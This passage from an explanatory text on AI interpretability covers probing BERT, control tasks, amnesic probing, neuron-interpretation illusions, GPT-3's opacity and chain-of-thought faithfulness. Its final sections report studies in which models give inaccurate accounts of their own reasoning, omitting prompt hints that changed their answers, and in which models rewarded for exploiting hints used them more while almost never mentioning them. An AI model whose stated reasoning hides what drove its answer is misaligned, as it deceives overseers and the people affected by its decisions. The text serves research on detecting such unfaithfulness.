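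The researchers blamed the training data more than BERT's design. An earlier study had found that the same pretrained model was good at choosing verb forms that agree with their subjects, which requires some way of telling subjects from objects. This suggests that BERT's vectors contained the information needed for the swapped sentences but that the fine-tuned model didn't use it. Test answers alone can't confirm this, because missing and unused information can lead to the same wrong answer.

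### Reading information out of the vectors

Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's internal vectors contain. A probe is a small classifier with only those vectors as its input. To test for word classes, such as noun and verb, a researcher would:

1. freeze BERT's parameters, so that nothing in the experiment can change them;
2. run sentences through BERT in which linguists have marked the class of every word, and save each word's vector at a chosen layer;
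3. train the probe to predict the class from the vector;
4. test the probe on new sentences.

If the probe predicts word class accurately, the vectors must contain information that correlates with word class. Researchers freeze BERT's weights while the probe trains because training could otherwise add that information to the vectors. The simplest probe is a linear one, which computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

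In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning designed a probe that recovers the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. Linguists often draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The letter about the refund arrived", the words "refund" and "arrived" stand next to each other, but both link to "letter", so they are two steps apart in the tree. The structural probe looks for a single matrix B that turns the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words into this distance:

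d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Suppose the vectors for "refund" and "arrived" differ by (1, 1, 5), and B keeps only the first two entries. The distance is then 1² + 1² = 2, as in the tree, and whatever the third entry represents is ignored. Training adjusts B to make these distances match the linguists' trees as closely as possible. A standard algorithm can then build a tree for a new sentence from the predicted distances, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains.

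According to *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), the method worked much better on the vectors of BERT and ELMo, an earlier pretrained model based on recurrent networks, than on vectors that represented each word without its context. Other researchers later applied it to a multilingual version of BERT. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that one probe could reconstruct the distances in all the languages tested, although BERT's pretraining had included no grammatical labels.

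### Which layer holds what

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to find where in BERT different kinds of information appear. Older language software labelled word classes, then worked out the grammar, then identified who did what to whom, and finally found which expressions referred to the same thing, a task called coreference.

For each task, the researchers trained a series of probes. The earliest had only the vectors that go into BERT's first layer, and each later probe could also use one more layer. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in the score from adding layer ℓ, the average layer at which the task gets solved is

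Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

If the score rises by 10 points at layer 1, 5 at layer 2 and 5 at layer 4, this average is (10 + 10 + 20)/20 = 2.

The tasks followed the traditional order in both sizes of BERT, with word classes earliest and coreference last. The order could differ for individual sentences. In a sports report where someone "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. After the probes identified it as the thing that got "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, meaning the team.

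The order holds only on average, and many cases were easy. A probe got 89% of word classes right even before BERT's first layer, because most words usually belong to one class. Tenney and colleagues warned that a probe can miss a pattern that is present, and that finding one doesn't show how BERT uses it.

### When the probe does the learning

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorises that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb". The probe would be right about most uses of "walk", even if the vector contained no grammatical information.

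Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Walk" might always count as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as

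selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units identified word classes with 97.3% accuracy, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real task, at 97.2%, but got only 71.2% of the random labels right, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. The linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo because that probe had less capacity to memorise.

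Selectivity can also change a conclusion about layers. Linear probes identified word classes slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because its vectors make individual words easier to identify. A ranking of layers by accuracy alone, such as the one for BERT, could have the same problem.

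*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself, and the method got 74.5% of the random labels in a control task right. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone.

Researchers still use the idea, usually with a control suited to the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents selectivity as the check on a high probe score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which internal states would work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the models' written reasoning worked more often, so a probe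 could have done well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher by 0.28 and 0.26 on average.

### Removing information to see whether BERT uses it

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. A later layer may multiply the relevant numbers by zero, or the information may be a by-product of something else the network computes. Researchers can test whether BERT uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing whether the output changes.

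Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) called their version of this test *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as word class, found the directions in BERT's vectors that the probe relied on, and deleted them. For one direction w, the vector h becomes

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w·h is 4 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h′ is (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The weighted sum w·h′ is zero, so this probe can no longer separate the vectors. The researchers then trained a new probe on the altered vectors, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always choosing the most common class. They then passed the final vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how well it still predicted words.

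Deleting any direction from a vector may damage it, so the researchers also deleted an equal number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was in BERT's input, and BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time when the vectors were intact.

| Property removed | Accuracy of the probe before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
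|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's last layer clearly contained information about where phrases begin and end, since tests for it scored well above the 59% or so that always giving the most common answer would have scored. Removing this information didn't make BERT worse at predicting words, but removing information about word class made it much worse. When the researchers hid the words from BERT, as in pretraining, the loss of word class mostly affected small grammatical words. Accuracy on words like "the" and "a" dropped from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT now predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and".

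Across the six properties in the study, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property worsened BERT's predictions. Six is a small number, and one result is hard to interpret. To remove the grammatical links between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of the 768 directions in each vector. This lowered BERT's accuracy to 7%, but deleting as many random directions lowered it to 12%.

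The results also differed in part from the layer order found with ordinary probes. With the words visible, removing information about word class did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, although probes could detect it accurately in every layer. With the words hidden, layer 3 and its neighbours mattered too. Phrase boundaries may also matter in the middle layers, even if the last layer doesn't use them.

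The method removes only what a linear probe can detect. Later layers sometimes recovered the deleted property, and deleting a property can also remove other information correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore advised caution in drawing causal conclusions. Still, the result for phrase boundaries is a clear counterexample to the assumption that BERT uses whatever a probe can detect.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

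Some researchers tried to interpret BERT one unit, or neuron, at a time. The usual method is to run many sentences through the network, pick out those that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for neuron 221 in the last layer of the smaller BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated the neuron most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, so it seemed to detect that topic.

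But when they gave the same network sentences from Wikipedia instead, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. When they gave it sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To see how common this was, the researchers had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most strongly, but in only 14% of randomly drawn sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in BERT's vectors, which mix all the neurons, gave patterns just as often as single neurons did, at 82%.

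Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences come from a different region each time. BERT also gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the top ten sentences for almost any direction tend to be close neighbours and will resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Finally, people see patterns too readily, and one annotator recorded 40 in 25 sets.

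The researchers leave open the possibility that some directions have a stable meaning. For about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. But looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such directions, because a sentence has many properties besides the one a neuron may respond to. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. An interpretation can fail on new text for much the same reason as a classifier that relies on a shortcut.

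### What the review of BERT research concluded

Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020). They wrote that it was clear BERT worked remarkably well, but less clear why.

The studies that Rogers and colleagues reviewed found a lot of linguistic information in BERT, but its behaviour often didn't reflect that information. Researchers could recover grammatical trees from its vectors, though not complete ones from its attention weights. In one study, BERT's predictions stayed the same when the researcher shuffled the words of a sentence or removed its subject and object. Rogers and colleagues suggested that BERT's grasp of grammar might be incomplete, or that its tasks might not require grammar. They thought the second explanation more likely, because extra training on grammar made little difference to BERT's results on other tasks.

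BERT's factual knowledge was similarly patchy. It could predict that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people. Some of its apparent knowledge came from stereotypes. For example, it predicted that anyone with an Italian-sounding name was Italian. BERT scored well on probes for names, but replacing the names in a coreference task changed 85% of its predictions.

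The review found that different probing methods could give contradictory results, so a single test was not enough. It recommended studying what BERT actually relies on to produce an answer, and gave amnesic probing as an example.

Later researchers often followed this advice by changing a network's internal vectors, but how to interpret these experiments is also disputed. One method replaces part of a vector with the corresponding part from another input, to see whether the output changes as expected. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that this could also create interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covered explanations people would consider good. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov's team had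 trained and evaluated the method. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) extended the warning to explanations based on simplified versions of a network.

Researchers still use Hewitt and Manning's probe, although BERT no longer tops the rankings. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the same procedure to newer language models. But *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is still unclear whether such probes detect abstract grammar or statistical regularities that usually go with it. For example, words that are close together in a sentence also tend to be close in its syntax tree.

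## GPT-3 and why the older methods no longer fitted

Most of the research on BERT was possible because Google had published the model's parameters. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release its 175 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as in the larger version of BERT. People also used GPT-3 differently. Developers had to fine-tune BERT for each task, but Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 its tasks in ordinary text without changing any parameters.

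### A task written into the input

An input for detecting complaints might contain a one-line instruction, a few letters each followed by the right label, and the new letter. GPT-3 continues the text, and the continuation is the answer. Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit into its 2,048-token input, usually 10 to 100. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% to 68.0% and then 71.2%. The last score was higher than that of any earlier fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had 1.5 billion parameters and mostly could not do tasks this way, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*. GPT-3 still did poorly at some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another.

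Brown and colleagues turned to prompting partly because of the kind of failure that researchers had just found in BERT. They cite Niven and Kao's argument test and McCoy's sentence pairs as signs that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may learn that dataset's quirks. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned, so it had no such dataset to learn from. It could still have learned a shortcut that runs through much of its pretraining text, and it might have been trained on the test itself, since test questions often end up on the web. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlaps and found little effect on most datasets, though they flagged or withheld a few results.

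"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" addresses explanation in a single clause, which lists among the limitations GPT-3 shares with most deep learning systems that "its decisions are not easily interpretable". OpenAI's researchers had access to every parameter and could have run any explanation method, so secrecy did not prevent them from explaining the model's decisions.

### What outsiders could reach

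From June 2020 outsiders could use GPT-3 through an interface, at first only by invitation. They sent text to OpenAI's servers and received a continuation and, on request, the probabilities of a few likely tokens at each step. OpenAI said it offered the model this way because selling access would help pay for its research, few others could run such large models, and the company could cut off anyone who misused them.

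| Method | What it needs | BERT | GPT-3 through the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, integrated gradients | The parameters | Yes | No |
| Attention weights | Values inside each layer | Yes | No |
| Probes | Vectors from each layer | Yes | No |
| Amnesic probing | The ability to change those vectors | Yes | No |
| LIME, SHAP, word deletion | Outputs for many altered inputs | Yes | Yes, for a fee |

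Researchers outside OpenAI could not be certain which network they were studying. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran experiments on GPT-3 for *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* and mention in a note that they assumed the interface gave them the 175-billion-parameter model. OpenAI switched off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat experiments on them.

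OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-3's parameters and could have released them at any time, but the model's size would have remained a technical obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, more than any single chip of the time could hold, so a university group with a copy would have needed several of the most expensive chips to run it. Choosing which attention heat map to examine would also have been harder, because GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads (96 in each of its 96 layers), compared with 144 in the smaller BERT. For a text of 500 tokens, GPT-3's heads compute up to 1.2 billion attention weights, compared with 36 million in BERT.

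### The price of one explanation

LIME looks like the natural method for a closed model, because it only runs the model on altered copies of the input. Its software makes 5,000 copies by default. As a rule of thumb, a transformer needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so one explanation takes

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens × copies

For a letter of 500 tokens, this gives

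- 2 × (1.1 × 10⁸) × 500 × 5,000 = 5.5 × 10¹⁴ for the smaller BERT;
- 2 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × 500 × 5,000 = 8.75 × 10¹⁷ for GPT-3.

GPT-3 needs about 1,600 times as many operations as BERT for the same explanation. On hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what a good chip of 2020 could sustain, the explanation takes under 6 seconds for BERT and almost two and a half hours for GPT-3. To explain one label for one letter, a customer would have had to send 2.5 million tokens through OpenAI's interface. At the 2021 price of 6 cents per thousand tokens for the largest model, that would have cost $150. These figures are rough because copies with deleted words are shorter than the original, but the ratio between the two models depends only on their size.

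Anyone with the parameters could have used integrated gradients, which with 50 steps needs 50 forward and 50 backward runs through the network. Each run takes about the same amount of computation, so the total is close to 100 runs instead of 5,000. The two obstacles therefore made each other worse, because the closed interface left only a method that needed many more runs, and the size of the model meant that each run took a lot of computation.

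Computing gets cheaper, so this part of the problem shrinks with time. Even in 2021, $150 for an explanation might have been acceptable in a dispute over a mortgage. It was far too expensive for work like that of Lapuschkin and colleagues, who had compared explanations of thousands of pictures and so exposed the copyright tag and the strip of sky beside the aeroplanes.

### Which output to explain

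Cost aside, it was no longer obvious what to explain. An attribution method divides up a single number, such as the score for "complaint". GPT-3 produces a text, and at each step it chooses among about 50,000 tokens. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is easier to handle as a sum of logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

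This sum is a single number, so LIME or integrated gradients can divide it up, but it applies to only one wording. Suppose a model answers a loan application with "refuse" (probability 0.6), "decline" (0.3) or "approve" (0.1). If someone deletes "self-employed" from the application, "refuse" and "decline" swap probabilities. A deletion test on "refuse" gives "self-employed" a score of 0.3, although the chance of being turned down is still 0.9. The user can add up the synonyms by hand when there are three possible answers, but nobody can list all the wordings of a 200-word letter that would amount to the same advice.

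Scoring each token of the answer separately does not help much. A 100-token answer to a 500-token prompt has 50,000 such scores, most of no interest. If the answer contains "credit history", the model probably wrote "history" because it had just written "credit". In 2022 Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed explaining why a model wrote one word rather than another, such as "refuse" rather than "approve", by calculating attributions for the difference between the two words' scores. This is a sensible fix when the user can name the alternative and the decision depends on one word.

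Prompts also make LIME harder to apply. A complaint detector built on BERT has its task in its parameters, so its input is only the letter. In a prompt, the instruction and the examples are also input, and LIME would delete words from them too. If it deletes "not" from the instruction "do not count requests for information", the model does a different task, and the user learns little about the letter from its answer. A careful user would delete words only from the letter, but then the explanation leaves out whatever the instruction and examples contributed.

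### Examples with the wrong labels

Prompting replaced millions of fine-tuned parameters with a page of plain language that contained everything the developer told the model about the task. This would have made the model's behaviour easier to explain if models used prompts the way people read them, but experiments soon gave reasons to doubt that they did.

In 2021 two groups, one led by Tony Zhao and the other by Yao Lu, found that reordering the examples in a prompt could move a model's accuracy from little better than guessing to near the best results of the time. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders, and to a human reader all 24 describe the same task.

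Min and colleagues then replaced the correct labels in some prompts with random ones, so that a hateful tweet might appear as "not hateful". They tested six models, from one with 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 26 datasets ranging from hate speech detection to question answering. They used two ways of reading off each model's answer, and each prompt normally contained 16 examples. With random labels, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

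Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the settings tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points for models that had to produce the label themselves. Examples without any labels were mostly no better than no examples. The examples seem to have mainly shown a model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible, and how to lay them out. Pretraining had already given the model some way of matching texts to answers.

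Random labels are a mild test, though, because if there are only two possible labels, about half of the random ones will be right by chance. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong, but only on two of the smaller models. In three of four comparisons, the models kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of having examples. In the fourth, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points. They tested GPT-3 only with random labels, on six of the 26 datasets.

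The result depended on model size. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels in the examples, so that good film reviews were marked negative and bad ones positive. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The largest, including later versions of GPT-3, often gave the reversed ones, and some scored well below chance.

Suppose a lender puts 16 of its past decisions into a prompt to convey its policy. A small model may disregard the policy and assess applicants by what it learned in pretraining. A large one may follow the policy but also repeat any mistakes in those decisions. The lender can't tell from the prompt which is happening, but it can find out by reversing the labels and running the model again. It would have to repeat this test whenever it switched models.

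Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples it reads or recognises one it met in pretraining. They thought that unscrambling words was probably new to the model, but that it must have learned translation in pretraining. For ordinary classification, the random-label result suggests that the models Min and colleagues tested were recognising tasks rather than learning them. Researchers later traced part of the copying from examples to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

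The GPT-3 team also described a bias that nobody could explain. They gave the model openings like "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. On a logarithmic scale where zero means no preference and negative values favour male words, the average was −1.11. It was −2.14 for openings like "The competent detective was a", but only −1.15 with "incompetent". Perhaps writers use "competent" more often of men, but checking this would require searching the training text or looking inside the network.

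### Too much text to check

Researchers had traced both the asthma rule and the horse detector's shortcut to the training data. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021) argued that the larger a model is, the harder it is to understand what is in its training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 25 years to read the text Google used to train BERT and about 700 years to read GPT-3's.

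Bender and colleagues call it documentation debt when developers collect data without documenting it and end up with a collection too big to document afterwards. People harmed by a model trained on such data have no way to find out why. Bender and colleagues propose that developers budget for documentation at the start of a project and collect only as much text as the budget covers, which would have all but ruled out building GPT-3 in 2020.

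Their criticism concerns where a model's behaviour comes from, not how the network computes its answer. A public dataset helps researchers trace the source. Because GPT-J's training text is public, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues could count how often numbers appeared in it, and in 2022 they showed that the model did arithmetic more accurately with the common ones. But even a well-documented dataset would not show what a network has learned from it. Researchers in the 1990s had the complete pneumonia records, and nobody noticed that chronic lung disease seemed to protect patients until Caruana's team plotted what a model had learned.

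More than 100 researchers, most of them at Stanford, published a broader criticism in August 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a network like BERT or GPT-3 that other systems build on, and warned that a defect in one such model would pass to every product that used it. They also conceded that the field did not clearly understand how these models work, when they fail, or what they can do. Not knowing what a model can do was a new problem. A horse detector is built for a known task, but people kept finding abilities in GPT-3 that nobody had designed or tested for.

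The Stanford report also raised the question of whether an explanation of how a network does one task, such as detecting complaints, still holds when a different prompt makes it do another, such as translating. Bolukbasi's neuron in BERT, whose apparent meaning changed between Quora and Wikipedia, suggests that we shouldn't assume it does.

### Later versions of the criticism

Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl once asked ChatGPT to summarise one of their own papers. They spotted the invented author names at once, but Ehsan almost missed a plausible third dimension that ChatGPT had added to a framework with only two. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) use the episode to separate the two obstacles that GPT-3 had combined. They had no access to ChatGPT's parameters, and they doubt that the parameters would have helped. They write that knowing what activates neuron 2142 is of no use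 to a student who wants help with homework.

They instead recommend tools that can help people decide when to rely on a model. Software could break a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check, or show a salesman that most of his colleagues had rejected the price an AI recommended. These tools don't explain why the model gave its answer, so they would be little help to an applicant with a legal right to know the reason for a refusal.

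Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of nearly fifty researchers, go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that post-hoc explanation of deep networks and language models for ordinary users has failed, and that experts should verify the outputs instead. They would still study what happens inside a network, but would not present this work to users as a reason to trust the result. London argued something close to this for medicine in 2019, and both arguments have the same weakness when applied to lending.

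Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, observed in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the abilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. In 2026 he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that the opportunity to understand AI was shrinking. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* lists two developments behind the warning: AI systems have begun to design and refine other AI systems, and they are getting better at modelling people, including their fears and their need to belong, while people understand AI less and less.

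The first of these adds a concern to the complaints of 2021. People at OpenAI chose GPT-3's design and training text, and could at least explain those choices. If an AI system makes such choices, its developers may no longer know the reasons for them. Whether the gap is widening also depends on how fast understanding grows, which researchers sharply disagree about.

### Whether size made the problem worse

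One could reply that GPT-3 was opaque in the same way as its predecessors, only more so. Brown and colleagues seem to have thought so, since they listed poor interpretability among the faults of most deep learning systems. Nobody could follow the 60 million parameters of the 2012 ImageNet winner either. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* adds that using a machine without understanding it is nothing new, since people ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them.

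This is right about following the calculation, since a person who can't work through 110 million parameters is no worse off with 175 billion. It overlooks the other changes, but several of those have little to do with size. Free text and tasks set by prompts would make attribution awkward even in a model a thousandth as large, and the closed interface was a business decision. The changes that can fairly be blamed on size are the extra computation each explanation needs, the larger amount of training text, and differences in behaviour such as the response to reversed labels.

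Open models have solved part of the access problem. In May 2022 Meta offered researchers the parameters of OPT, a language model as large as GPT-3. Two months later BigScience, an international project, released the slightly larger BLOOM for anyone to download. Two years after GPT-3, outsiders with the hardware could therefore compute gradients and train probes at that scale. But what they learn about BLOOM may not apply to another company's model. An applicant rejected using a closed model still has nothing to inspect, and Ehsan and Riedl point out that the most popular chatbots were all closed.

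Larger models have also brought new ways to explain models. Unlike BERT, they can give reasons in words or write out their reasoning before an answer, which is called a chain of thought. Researchers can also use them to study other networks. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Nick Cammarata, who worked on this, could interpret only 1.7% of them. On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that bad tools and a lack of imagination had made networks look more obscure than they are. After using newer AI tools, he thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the same GPT-2 neurons have one main meaning, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports.

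Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken this as proof that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated things. Cammarata says it detects a V shape. It also responds to foxes' faces and pointed flames, and rounded shapes inhibit it.

He also expects larger models to be easier to interpret because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise, as he writes in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's response) had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If this holds up, the individual parts of a large network may be easier to understand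 than those of a small one, contrary to what most critics of GPT-3 assumed.

There are good reasons to wait. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is important, warns that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata himself calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. A broad enough description will fit almost any neuron, so a description should be tested on whether it predicts the neuron's response to inputs that nobody looked at when writing it. The V shape seems to pass this test, at least for flames and foxes.

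Labelling the neurons would also leave much of an answer unexplained. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and according to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a neuron for pointed objects might take part in something quite different when active together with others. A lender with a perfect label for every neuron would still have to work out which combinations had led to an applicant's rejection.

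## Language models that explain themselves in words

A lender whose language model has refused a loan could ask the model why. The reply would be much easier to read than a heat map or a list of neurons, but it is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful to what the model computed.

### Reasons after the answer and reasoning before it

After a model writes "refuse", it produces its reason one token at a time, like any other text. The refusal is part of its input, so it writes words that are likely to follow a refusal. Attention gives it access to the internal vectors that led to the refusal, but training rewards text that resembles human explanations or that people like. Training doesn't reward accurate reports about those vectors, because nobody has a correct report to compare them with.

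In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced the calculation inside the network found that it relied partly on something like a table of approximate sums. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

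A chain of thought comes before the answer. The user asks the model to reason step by step, and each step it writes becomes input for everything that follows, so the reasoning can affect the answer. If x is the prompt, c a chain of thought and y the answer, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. This still doesn't make the chain faithful. The last term depends on x as well as c, so the model can take its answer straight from the prompt and ignore its own reasoning. And because the chain itself depends on x, something in the prompt can steer the reasoning without appearing in it.

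### A prompt in which the answer is always (A)

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues looked for influences on models' answers that their written reasoning left out. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked (A) and wrote detailed reasoning to support it, but never mentioned the pattern. When prompts favoured wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

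The test compares two versions of a prompt that differ only in the bias. If the answer changes, the bias caused the change, and reasoning that discusses only the content of the question omits the cause.

The method also works with a hint planted in the question. Barez and colleagues use the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A test on this question would go as follows:

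1. Run the model without a hint. It works out the third side as √(25 + 144) = 13 and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30, which is correct.
2. Add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt and run the model again. Suppose it again finds that the third side is 13, but then writes 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and answers 32.
3. Compare the answers. The second one differs from the first and matches the hint, so the hint counts as having influenced it.
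4. Search the second chain of thought for the hint. A sentence like "the prompt gives the sum as 32" would count as acknowledging it. If there is nothing of the kind, the chain is unfaithful.

Someone who read only the second chain would blame careless addition and might give the model a calculator, even though a line in the prompt caused the error. But a single pair of runs can mislead, because the output can be partly random. If the model answers 32 in 2 of 100 runs without the hint and in 72 of 100 with it, the hint accounts for about 70 of the 72 answers, but nobody can tell which ones.

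### How often reasoning models mention a hint

The models Turpin tested reasoned in writing only because they were prompted to. Since 2024 developers have also trained reasoning models, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. These models write a long chain of thought before every answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen's team also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, the model used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

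Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public parameters. He ran each model on 498 exam questions without a hint, then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option. Five of the hints were sentences or data added to the prompt. They switched the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 runs, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Share of switched answers with the hint acknowledged |
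|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the rate was not clearly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8% of the time, nearly twice as often as in Chen's test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more lenient, and that the model may have changed between the two tests.

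The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. A second method, which first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9% and 68.3%. These percentages are therefore poor measures of how faithful a particular model is, but by either method, a hint often changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

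By a rough keyword count, the hint came up in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender would normally send a refused applicant only the final answer, so a lender that keeps the reasoning has a better record of the decision than the applicant does.

### Cutting the reasoning short

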